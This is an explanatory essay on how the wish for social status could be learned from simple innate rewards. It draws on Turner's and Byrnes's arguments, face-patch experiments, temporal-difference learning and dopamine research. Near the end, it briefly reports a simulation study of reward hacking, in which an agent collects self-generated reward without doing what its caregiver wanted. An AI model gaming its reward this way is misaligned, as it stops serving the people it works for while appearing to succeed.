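# How complex social values might be learned from simple innate rewards, and what human development shows

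## Why the wish for status is a puzzle for learning theory

People seek food, warmth and relief from pain, and they also seek respect, influence and a good reputation. Biologists can explain fairly well how the body makes food attractive, but it is much less clear how it makes a good reputation attractive. The difficulty starts with detecting one. Sugar has a fixed chemistry, so genes can encode receptors on the tongue that respond to it, and these work just as well on a soft drink that none of the drinker's ancestors ever tasted. A brain that treats the receptors' signal as good will seek sweet things without any teaching.

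Status in a group has no chemical signature that an innate reward could detect. It may show in whom the captains pick first for a team at school, in the stripes on a soldier's sleeve, or in the number next to a username on an internet forum. A newborn knows nothing of teams or stripes, and forums are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, stress that status depends on its setting. The same woman may have high status at work and low status in her family, and athletic ability earns respect in a sports team but little among engineers, because it does not help them finish their work.

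The signs of status can also change within a lifetime. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, describe fieldwork by von Rueden and colleagues among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Good hunters were still respected, but hunting skill no longer affected who had influence when a community meeting settled a dispute, while schooling and fluent Spanish did. A young Tsimane man who wants a say in village affairs now benefits from schooling and Spanish, which his grandfather could probably have ignored.

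Even a complete list of local signs would not be enough, because status is relative and depends on what other people think. *Striving for superiority* reports a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, who felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. Anderson and colleagues point out that a high income brings a person no deference from equally rich neighbours. An incompetent person who seems confident can also win deference that his skill does not merit. So someone who wants status wants other people to think more highly of him than they do of others, and no receptor responds to that.

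### Rewards, values and the world model

An innate reward is a signal that reinforces behaviour (makes it more likely next time) without the animal having to learn that the signal is good. Sweetness is the standard example, and the relief of cold water on a burn is another. Many psychologists call this a "primary reward". A learned value is the worth that an event or idea acquires through its connection with rewards. The jingle of an ice-cream van means nothing to a baby, but it delights a six-year-old who has bought ice cream from the van a few times, even before any ice cream appears. Thoughts can acquire value too. In *Big picture of motivation*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher with a detailed theory of motivation in the brain, gives the example of the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now". The thought alone is enough for brain circuits to predict a sweet taste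 very soon.

The reward function is the rule that determines reward from the state of the body and the senses. Because reward depends partly on the state of the body, the fifth slice of cake is less rewarding than the first. The theories discussed here assume that genes set most of this rule.

A person's world model is their learned concepts and expectations about how things and people behave, such as that milk spills or that a teacher's raised eyebrow means trouble. In an example from Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of another scientist whose work he admires. He could hardly feel that particular shame unless his world model included the concept of an important scientist. People in industrial societies have to learn that concept, and on Byrnes's theory it is not part of the mostly fixed circuitry that issues rewards.

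The reward function works on signals from the body and the senses, while status is an idea in the world model. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot wire up a circuit to detect the thought that another person ranks higher. Yet most people come to care about status, often a great deal, so a learning theory has to explain how the idea gets its value.

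Researchers have no agreed list of the social events that count as innate rewards. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experimental studies of humans and animals, and they describe a field divided over which social rewards are primary. Some researchers hold that all social rewards are secondary, and that infants acquire them early because company serves basic needs such as food and shelter. Others think that humans are biologically predisposed to like certain things, such as happy faces and touch. Fat and sugar are known to make food more rewarding, but nobody has a comparable account of what being social adds to a reward. This matters for status because a theory that starts from the premise that approval is rewarding may have assumed most of what it was supposed to explain.

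### Prestige and dominance

Status is a person's standing in a group, and it shows in the deference, attention and influence that others grant them. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways to gain it. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, as when a boy always gets the swing because the other children fear his fists. Prestige is deference that others give freely, as when children crowd around a girl because she draws wonderful horses.

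One explanation of prestige starts from copying. Humans depend heavily on skills they learn from one another, so natural selection favoured learners who could identify the most successful people and imitate them. Good imitation requires time close to the model, so learners evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with the people they wanted to copy, offering deference in exchange for access to information. Once many people did this, a newcomer could find someone worth copying by looking for whoever seemed popular. Jiménez and Mesoudi explain why this shortcut would be useful. When game is large, scattered and unpredictable, a hunter's catch depends on more than his skill, and it is easier to notice whom other people watch than to observe the long run of hunts needed to judge that skill directly.

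This theory mainly explains why people give deference, rather than why they want to receive it. Evolution offers a general explanation for wanting it. People at the top of a hierarchy have better access to resources, and in many societies they have more children, so natural selection would favour people who want high rank. But this does not explain how an individual brain comes to want it, which is the question for learning theory.

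That question takes a different form for each route. Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, note that dominance produces fear and avoidance, while prestige produces admiration and a wish to come closer. Dominance also has fairly simple physical cues, such as size and strength, and an immediate reward (the swing). Prestige depends on whatever skill the group happens to value, so it looks harder to explain with a theory built on crude rewards. Such a theory may still be able to explain it, because the behaviour of admirers, who look, listen and gather round, varies much less from place to place than the skills do. If genes supply any cue to prestige, it seems more likely to be the behaviour of onlookers than a particular skill such as drawing horses.

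In practice, prestige and dominance overlap. A popular leader can use his followers to punish people who cross him, so his prestige becomes a source of dominance. A recruit may both fear and admire the same sergeant. This overlap makes prestige hard to measure separately. When Reyes-García and colleagues asked Tsimane villagers to list the important men in their village, 72% of the nominations went to holders of formal positions and only 2.5% to men named for their knowledge. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that such a question mixes prestige with power. Researchers also disagree about how much dominance matters among humans. Some hold that coercion plays little or no part in human rank. Chen Zeng and colleagues grant that norms, weapons and the freedom to leave a group have reduced dominance, but they maintain that it remains a workable way to gain status in many settings. Researchers still use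 the distinction in fieldwork, for instance in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, a study of social networks in rural Colombia by Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025).

Anderson and colleagues define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which makes it the same thing as prestige. They also distinguish status from belonging, because a person can be well liked in a group and still have little influence in it. Their review leaves out studies of dominance, so it provides little evidence about the wish to be feared.

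### Three claims about one child

Suppose an eight-year-old, Nina, has taught herself to walk on her hands because a small crowd gathers whenever she does it at break. She wants her classmates to admire her. Psychologists might call this wish natural, which could mean any of three things.

The first claim is that genes specify the value itself. On this view, Nina would have wanted admiration whatever happened to her, and she has only learned from experience that handstands win it at this school. Maslow, whom Anderson and colleagues quote, took a position close to this in 1943 when he wrote of an innate desire for reputation or prestige. The difficulty is that people would also have to inherit some way of recognising admiration in settings as different as the playground, barracks and comment thread described above.

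According to the second claim, genes specify rewards and cues from which Nina learns the value. Perhaps smiling faces turned towards her, warm voices and being picked up all felt good from the start. Over several years, these things kept happening when people thought well of her. As her world model grew to include the idea of people thinking well of her, that idea became valuable to her in itself. Now she practises alone in the garden and enjoys an imagined crowd. Byrnes offers roughly this sort of theory in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, which proposes an innate "drive to feel liked / admired", closely related to status-seeking but not identical with it. The name makes it sound like the first claim, but Byrnes accepts that he must explain how simple circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce the drive, and he expects status-seeking to arise from the drive combined with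 a good deal of learning.

The third claim is that admiration is only a means to other rewards. Children who admire Nina share their sweets with her, let her choose the game and invite her to birthday parties. On this view, she has noticed this and practises her handstands much as an adult works for wages. If the sweets and invitations came anyway, she would stop caring what the other children thought of her. Leary and colleagues and Sheldon have put forward a well-known version of this claim, in which the desire for status is a by-product of the need to belong, and people seek esteem to secure acceptance. This version solves less of the puzzle than it appears to, because acceptance is also a fact about other people's minds, and a theory that treats the need for it as basic still has to explain how the brain detects it.

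Many observations fit all three claims equally well. Suppose Nina moves to a school where nobody cares about handstands and everybody plays chess, and she takes up chess. On the first claim, she has found a new way to reach an inborn goal. On the second, she is applying a learned value in a new setting. On the third, she has learned that chess now leads to invitations. A case in which the admiration continued but the perks stopped would be more informative. She should lose interest in admiration if it was only a means to the perks, and stay interested, at least for some time, if she valued it for itself. To separate the first claim from the second, one would also have to know how she came to value admiration, and whether a child whose early life lacked the relevant rewards and cues would have come to value it too.

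Anderson and colleagues ask whether the desire for status is "fundamental". One of their criteria is that it must be nonderivative, meaning that people pursue status as an end and not as a by-product of some other motive. They test this mostly by checking whether status still predicts well-being after controlling for belonging, and they find that it does. For example, in Tay and Diener's study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt that others respected them reported higher well-being in every region, and the link did not depend on their feeling of belonging. This is good evidence against the version of the third claim that derives the desire for status from belonging. It is weaker evidence against versions that appeal to material perks, and it does not help decide between the first two claims, because a value learned in childhood can be an end in itself by the age of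 thirty.

The same goes for universality, another of their criteria. The review gives two possible explanations for a status motive, and both predict that it would be found worldwide. Evolution may have favoured it, or social life may be enough to produce it in nearly everyone, since every human group seems to have differences of rank and to reward those at the top with attention, privileges and influence.

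### Who has worked on the question

Learning theorists first approached the question through hunger and thirst, asking how much of the rest of motivation could grow out of a few bodily drives. Developmental psychologists ask what infants respond to before they have had much chance to learn, and how children take over the standards of the adults around them. Since Edward Westermarck in 1891, students of incest avoidance have studied a parallel case, in which people who grow up together tend not to desire each other, although no sense organ detects a sibling as such. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, took up the question in about 2022. They want to know how evolution shaped human motives when, like AI developers, it had to work through a learning system whose concepts could not be known in advance. Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability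 of human values* (2022) draws on behaviour genetics to criticise one such account, shard theory, which it attributes mostly to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. Byrnes has continued to revise his own account, most recently in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* treats the status drive as one of evolution's successes. Much of this newer work has appeared as forum essays and preprints, and its proposals about particular brain circuits are still largely untested.

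## Can genes point at an abstract idea?

Genes can equip the tongue to detect sugar, but it is less obvious that they could equip the brain to detect a thought, such as the thought that someone outranks you. Turner thinks they very probably cannot. If he is right, the desire for status can't be explained by saying that genes attached a reward to the idea of status, and a longer explanation is needed.

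### Turner's argument

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* starts with a software problem. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that cares about trees. They expect it to learn the concept of a tree during training, and they want to write code beforehand that will inspect the trained network and count the trees the AI believes there are. But before training, they can't tell which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Turner thinks the same problem keeps genes from referring to concepts in the human brain.

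1. People learn concepts such as death, family and rank during their lives.
2. These concepts probably form in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, where the detailed connections are probably random to begin with. Nobody could predict which cells will carry a given concept. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. To wire a detector to a concept, genes would have to connect it to cells that carry that concept in every brain.
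4. So genes cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks "she outranks me" and stays silent otherwise.

This argument doesn't apply to the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the retina lie in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers reward. Turner's claim is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. He denies only that genes can hard-wire a detector for the finished concept. He accepts that they indirectly shape the whole adult brain and every concept in it, much as engineers shape a network by choosing its training method and data.

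He sets out three possible conclusions, at least one of which must be true. Evolution may have solved the problem in a way that AI developers could also find, it may have solved it in a way they cannot copy, or genes may be unable to directly address most of the mental events that interest us. He draws the third conclusion. The difference between the first two matters to AI developers, but for psychology both mean that evolution solved the problem.

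One objection to the second premise is that concepts might form in predictable places. Every sighted child learns to see edges, then shapes, then people. If the concept of a person always ended up in the same position relative to the areas for edges and shapes, genes could place a detector there. Turner argues that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should lie somewhere else, and a detector in the usual place would miss it. Blind people would then lack whatever concern for others the detector produces. Since they do care about other people, the detector either does little or, as Turner thinks, does not exist.

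Turner concedes that this rules out only one design. A circuit might, for instance, find a concept by what activates it rather than by its location. He first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of Daniel Lehrman's 1950s critique of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz had regarded pecking in chicks as innate, and Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements inside the egg. That research is a good reason to distrust "innate" as an explanation, but it has little bearing on whether a circuit could locate a concept.

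### Rita's remark

Byrnes calls his version of the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines being hurt when an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply she thinks he is stupid. To be hurt, he has to know who Rita is, follow her grammar, know something about politics and work out what she left unsaid. He learned all of this during his life, and his brain represents it as a pattern of firing among unlabeled neurons. Yet on his theory, the hurt comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which genes built before he had heard of Rita or politics. The problem is to explain how the learned pattern triggers that circuit.

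Turner and Byrnes draw different lessons from much the same difficulty. Turner takes it as evidence that genes hard-wire only fairly simple machinery. Byrnes is confident that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, so he takes it as a design problem that evolution must have solved. These positions are compatible if the solution is indirect, like the one Byrnes proposes, in which a circuit responds to traces of other people's feelings. He also admits that a critic could instead conclude that the problem has no solution and reject the idea that people learn their concepts from scratch.

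The brain could learn the connection only with feedback. With the ice-cream van, the sweet taste follows the jingle and confirms that it was good news. The taste is a teaching signal, a signal from outside the learning system that indicates whether the system's last guess or action was right or good. Rewards and error signals are both teaching signals. So if Byrnes learned to be hurt by remarks like Rita's, some teaching signal must have marked earlier remarks of that sort as bad. It cannot have been the pain of being thought stupid, because that pain is what the theory has to explain.

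When he was small, such remarks may have come with a harsh voice, a frown, or other children laughing and turning away, and genes could specify a response to some of those signals. But Rita may have spoken pleasantly, and people can feel insulted by a typed message that has no voice or face, so the theory also has to explain how the response spread from the frown to the meaning. Learning explains this only if we can identify the signal and show that it occurs often enough, and at the right moments, to teach the right lesson. Asterisk's essay describes a 2016 suggestion about the general form such an answer might take. Evolution may have built many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning works to reduce), each of which trains a different part of the cortex.

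### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Both arguments are clearest if the cortex starts life with no useful content. Turner says this would be enough for his conclusion, which could also hold without it. Byrnes defends the view at length in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). By his definition, a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output helps the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something. He compares this to memory, which is very useful but holds nothing worth recalling at the start. He thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do useful work from birth.

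Learning from scratch is some way from starting as a blank slate, because genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns. It can even produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and every bird of its species ends up with much the same song.

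Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex is useless at birth, other parts of the brain must produce whatever newborns do well. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over only slowly in the first year and beyond. Newborn behavior can be hard to interpret. Babies stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so when they do it after an adult does, they may not be imitating him, although two respected books present this imitation as fact. Older infants' behavior may be learned, since even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds.

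Another argument is based on the size of the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals in many combinations, and Byrnes finds it hard to imagine that genes dictate every one of those connections. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If the mixing is random at this small scale, the cells that receive the mixed signals have to learn how to use them. Many areas of the cortex have similar mixing cells. This argument applies only to single cells, so whole regions may still have predictable jobs.

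Byrnes puts most weight on how often assuming learning from scratch leads him to satisfying explanations for other facts about the brain. Others have reason to give this less weight, because he is the one who judges which explanations are satisfying. He is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, and expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, argues for more inborn structure, using "innate" to mean "unlearned". He argues that people learn through many specialised systems, each of which contains some unlearned information about its subject. He looks for abilities that natural selection would probably have favoured, that appear in people everywhere, and that show up early in infancy with little chance to learn them. One of his animal examples is the desert ant, which wanders over featureless sand until it finds food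 and then walks straight home. It keeps a running tally of its direction, worked out from the sun, and its distance, estimated from its steps. This is a kind of learning, since the ant finds out where its nest is, but the ant did not learn the method from rewards.

Ants have no cortex, so Byrnes could accept this example without changing his mind. He and Carruthers are closer than their labels suggest, because Byrnes would still speak of learning from scratch if 50,000 patches of cortex ran 50,000 different learning algorithms. They disagree about whether any patch starts out with content. This could matter a good deal for status, since one of the systems Carruthers discusses is an innate faculty for representing what other people think and feel. If such a faculty exists and lies in the same place in every brain, genes might be able to build a circuit that detects, from activity there, that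 somebody thinks well of you. Turner's argument would then be weakest for the kind of thought that status depends on. But Carruthers also appeals to learning to explain the values of a particular culture, with innate emotional mechanisms making that learning fast.

### Faces, monkeys and people born blind

Faces offer a partial test. They matter to all social primates, and adult monkeys and humans process them in patches of cortex whose location varies little between individuals. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that the patches are innate.

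For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques whose carers wore welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogate mothers and daily play, and they could hear and smell other monkeys, but they saw no faces apart from some pictures during later test sessions. The researchers scanned them as they looked at pictures and compared them with four monkeys that had grown up seeing faces. By 200 days, all four controls had clear face patches, while the other three monkeys had weak, inconsistent or missing responses to faces. These three still had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the normal places, and a normal map of the visual field, which suggests that the deficit was specific to the one category they had not seen.

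The monkeys also differed in where they looked. Given pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four controls looked longer at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands. This counts against the idea that learning starts from an inborn attraction to faces. But the researchers showed the deprived monkeys no faces before they were 90 days old, so an early attraction could have disappeared by then. A critic could also argue that the face patches may have been innate and withered from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that disappears without experience is weak and hard to distinguish from learning. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review that describes the experiment, adds that the face areas never reached normal strength even after the monkeys had seen faces. The sample is very small, but the result fits Byrnes's view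 well.

The research on blind people supports Turner less well. His argument requires their brains to be organised very differently, and in some respects they are. *Using structural and functional brain imaging to uncover how the brain adapts* describes a 1998 experiment by Sadato and colleagues in which reading Braille strongly activated parts of the brain that normally handle vision. But some of the usual layout remains. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports scans of 14 people born blind, who listened to sounds connected with faces, bodies, scenes and objects. The patterns of activity on the underside of their brains were similar enough to those of sighted people that the researchers could use them to predict which category a sighted person was looking at. This held even for participants born without eyes.

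Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020), in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, used touch instead. Fifteen people born blind handled 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes in the scanner, and faces produced a distinctive response in the same small area near the base of the skull as in sighted people. According to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, the area's pattern of connections with the rest of the brain predicted its exact location, and a model fitted to sighted people also worked for blind people. The match between blind and sighted people is imperfect. In *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020) played sounds from eight categories and found an organisation only partly similar to the one that vision produces.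 Still, Turner's claim looks overstated for faces and bodies, which are about as close as these experiments get to the concept of a person.

These findings can be reconciled with those from the monkeys. Blind people have touched faces and listened to voices all their lives, so their face area did not form without any experience of people. Arcaro and colleagues think that experience fills in a map already present at birth, and that faces end up in the part devoted to central vision because monkeys look straight at them. Looking cannot explain the location in people who have never seen, and Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections determine it instead. On either account, something present at birth helps determine where the face area forms, but this does not require an inborn picture of a face. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang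 and colleagues (2021) found that an artificial network trained on pictures without faces formed a face-selective module, though a less specialised one.

Because the face area is predictable, genes could perhaps connect it to the hypothalamus, which would then receive a signal whenever a face was present. Turner already accepts that genes could do this with a connection from the eye. To detect status, they would need a signal that the face belongs to somebody who outranks you or thinks you are stupid, and none of these experiments looked for an area that could provide one.

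### Signals from the body

A reader's review posted under Turner's essay raises another objection. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that controlled fear, hunger and the state of the body. The cortex receives signals from the body and learns to predict them along with everything else. The reviewer argues that a child's concept of a dangerous man with a weapon therefore develops partly as a way to predict a pounding heart. If so, the concept is connected to the old fear circuits from the start, and genes don't need to encode a way to locate it. The reviewer adds that anyone can check this, because merely thinking about such a man produces some of the fear.

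The anatomy allows for it. Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, describe pathways running both ways between the body and the cortex, through which the cortex helps to recognise and regulate bodily states. Fermin, Friston and Yamawaki (2022), in *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference*, propose a detailed model of how one region, the insula, might use prediction to process signals from the body, though they present it as opinion. In reply, Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits and that genes may have more access than he had supposed. He asked for evidence that this access extends to abstract concepts, the point in dispute.

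Introspection cannot settle that, because a person who had learned to fear weapons from films and warnings would feel the same shiver. The objection describes a plausible channel between concepts and old circuits, but learning builds that channel, so it is not an exception to Turner's rule against hard-wired detectors. It also brings back the question about Rita. A concept becomes tied to the body only if it helps predict something that happens in the body. The concept of an armed man could help predict fear or pain. For the idea of being admired, we still need to know which bodily event admiration predicted while the idea was forming, and why that event felt good.

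### What the argument rules out

Turner's argument limits what direct wiring can do. If people learn the idea of rank as late and in as many forms as they seem to, genes cannot attach a reward to it by specifying in advance which cells will carry it. The findings from blind people weaken this limit for broad categories such as faces, and an innate faculty for reading minds would weaken it further. Anyone who explains the wish for status by an inborn detector has to specify what the detector responds to and how it becomes linked to the learned idea.

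Even if genes cannot point at an abstract idea, that does not mean people acquire their values by association, through one thing repeatedly occurring with another that already felt good. A specialised learning system of the kind Carruthers favours would also be consistent with that limit, as would a circuit that picks out a concept by what activates it. Some laboratory results are also hard to explain by association. Carruthers points out that animals need about as many rewards to learn a cue when the reward comes late as when it comes early, provided that the gaps between trials grow in proportion. If learning were only the gradual strengthening of a link, the longer wait should make it harder. Miller's objection that values are heritable does not by itself show that genes can detect ideas, because genes can also influence values indirectly, for example by making one child more sensitive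 than another to a smile.

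## How an event acquires value from a reward

A neutral event can become rewarding if it regularly comes before something good. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and Wolfe demonstrated it in *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936). He taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that released a grape for each chip. The chimpanzees then worked for the chips, even when they had to wait to spend them, and preferred them to chips that bought nothing. A poker chip is no use to a chimpanzee in itself, so its value must have come from the grapes.

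Value can also pass from one learned signal to another, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. In Pavlov's laboratory, a dog learned that the ticking of a metronome came before food, and it began to salivate at the ticking. The experimenters then showed it a black square shortly before the metronome, without giving any food. After several pairings the dog salivated at the square too, though less than at the metronome. Pavlov could extend the chain to a third signal when he used electric shocks, but not when he used food.

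Clark Hull built a general theory of motivation around this principle. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that Hull traced all behaviour either to bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, or to drives that had gained their force through association with those needs. If he was right, a child comes to want admiration through a chain of pairings that starts with milk and warmth. Pavlov's difficulty suggests that a long chain would be fragile unless its middle links led to rewards of their own.

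### The learning rule

Computer scientists have a compact rule for this kind of learning, which they call temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the situation the learner is in, and s′ is the situation that follows.
- V(s) is the value of s, meaning the learner's current estimate of how much reward will follow from it.
- r is the innate reward that arrives between s and s′.
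- α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the estimate.
- γ is the discount factor, also between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less than immediate reward.

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old value. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward that has just arrived, plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before. If everything goes as expected, the error is zero and the value stays the same.

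Suppose a mother smiles at her baby just before each feed. The milk is a reward of 1, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On each trial the baby updates the value of the smile first and then the value of the feed. On the first trial the smile's value stays at 0, because the feed that follows it has no value yet, and then the milk raises the feed's value to 0.5. On the second trial the smile's value rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5), which is 0.225, and the feed's rises to 0.75. On the third trial the smile's value becomes 0.225 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225), or 0.45. With many more trials the feed's value would approach 1 and the smile's 0.9.

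The same arithmetic produces the laboratory results. If the baby now hears footsteps before the smile, the value of the footsteps rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45, about 0.2, before any milk arrives. This is second-order conditioning. The smile also works as a conditioned reinforcer, because its arrival produces a positive prediction error, which strengthens whatever the baby did just before, such as cooing.

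From the fourth trial the mother still smiles and still offers the bottle, but the bottle is empty.

| Trial | Milk? | Value of the smile afterwards | Value of the feed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no | 0.619 | 0.438 |
| 5 | no | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 6 | no | 0.352 | 0.109 |
| 7 | no | 0.225 | 0.055 |
| 8 | no | 0.137 | 0.027 |

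The smile's value rises once more on the fourth trial, because the baby updates it before finding out the bottle is empty. It then falls towards zero, a process called extinction. If the mother had smiled and walked away without offering a bottle, the smile's value would have halved at once, to 0.225, and halved again each time she repeated this. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them in a baby, and babies may like smiles for reasons unrelated to milk.

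### Dopamine and the prediction error

Some brain cells fire in a pattern that looks much like this prediction error. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys while the monkeys received drops of juice. At first the cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired in a burst at the signal and responded little to the juice itself. If the signal came and the juice did not, the cells fired less than usual at about the time the juice was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that a temporal-difference error would behave the same way. In the example above, the error likewise falls below zero, to −0.875, at the first empty bottle.

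Neuroscientists disagree about how well prediction error explains dopamine activity. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, which is hard to explain if dopamine signals surprise. They argue that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its likely cause. Kent Berridge has long held that dopamine makes a signal attractive, rather than teaching the animal what the signal is worth. Defenders of the prediction-error account reply that more elaborate versions of the rule, with a better treatment of time, can fit many of the results that seem to contradict it. The dispute is about how brains assign value to signals, and it doesn't affect the finding that Wolfe's chimpanzees worked for poker chips.

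### Why learned values ought to fade

Singh and colleagues note that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the primary reward continues to follow it often. This is a problem for any theory that derives the wish for status from simpler rewards, because adults keep many values that no longer lead to those rewards. A retired surgeon may get no money, referrals or invitations from her reputation and still lie awake over a slight from a former colleague.

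Extinction is less thorough than the rule implies. When Pavlov's dogs had stopped salivating at a signal, a rest often brought the response back, so they had not simply lost what they had learned. This might explain why an old craving returns. It explains less well the surgeon's concern for her reputation, which never went away.

Perhaps her rewards were always irregular. Once food stops coming, animals that received it only occasionally for pressing a lever keep pressing longer than animals that received it every time. The temporal-difference rule does not predict this by itself. If milk followed only half of the smiles, the smile's value would settle around 0.45 instead of 0.9, and empty bottles would then lower it at the same rate. To explain the persistence, we have to assume that the learner also judges whether anything has changed. A learner used to a reward every time will notice a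 single miss. If rewards come randomly one time in twenty, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 60% of the time, so ten failures in a row are weak evidence that the rewards have stopped.

Irregular reward delays extinction but does not prevent it, so it can't account for a value that lasts forty years with no reward at all. But the rewards may not have stopped, since former patients probably still thank the surgeon in the supermarket from time to time, and a good reputation continues to bring most people some benefit. Anyone who claims that a value has outlived its rewards would first have to show that the rewards stopped.

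Gordon Allport thought that adult motives often become independent of their origins. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) gives the example of a former sailor who longs for the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living. This describes the surgeon well, but it doesn't explain what keeps such a motive going, or why a person would probably soon stop enjoying the ice-cream van's jingle if the van kept coming with nothing to sell.

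Another possibility is that the reward never stopped because it was innate. Most psychologists came to believe this about curiosity. Harlow reported in 1950 that monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food, and that exploration stays appealing without any further pairing with food. Both observations count against Hull's theory, which would make curiosity a learned drive. The wish for status also seems to last, which is some evidence that an innate reward supports it. This evidence is weaker than for curiosity, because children have years to learn to want status.

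An innate reward would have to keep arriving to have this effect. If genes merely gave smiles a high starting value, experience would correct it like any other estimate. Singh and colleagues cite a related result about "shaping rewards", bonuses that engineers add to speed up an artificial agent's learning without changing which behaviour is best. Wiewiora showed that these bonuses are equivalent to different starting values, which the agent eventually corrects through experience.

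### An agent that rewards itself

People might also learn to produce the reward themselves. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated this with navigation tasks in which a caregiver's social feedback temporarily supplemented the environment's rewards. When the feedback stopped, an ordinary reinforcement learner unlearned its goal-directed behaviour, much as the baby stopped valuing the smile. Another agent had a component that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was present. After the caregiver left, this agent treated the predictions as rewards and continued to behave as before. The paper also tested how such an agent internalises rewards for benefiting others.

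The internal reward lasts after the smile loses its value, even though both come from experience with a caregiver. Each empty bottle lowers the value of the smile, but the internal model learns only from the caregiver's reactions, so it stops changing when those reactions end. This works only if the agent treats the caregiver's absence as missing information. If it counted every moment alone as a reaction of zero, the internal reward would fade too. A child would likewise need to distinguish a mother who is out of the room from one who has watched the handstand and is unimpressed.

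This mechanism explains more than Allport's label does, but the internal model also has to evaluate situations in which the caregiver never reacted. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore studied how well their agent generalised to tasks like those in its training and to harder ones. They also studied reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the caregiver wanted. A poorly trained model can reward behaviour that the caregiver would never have praised, when the caregiver is no longer there to correct it.

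In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated creatures revised their reward functions throughout their lives, and the population gave up a behaviour that had been rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful. People seem to keep some learned values and revise others. A woman may keep her mother's horror of debt but not of tattoos, and a theory of internalisation should eventually explain the difference.

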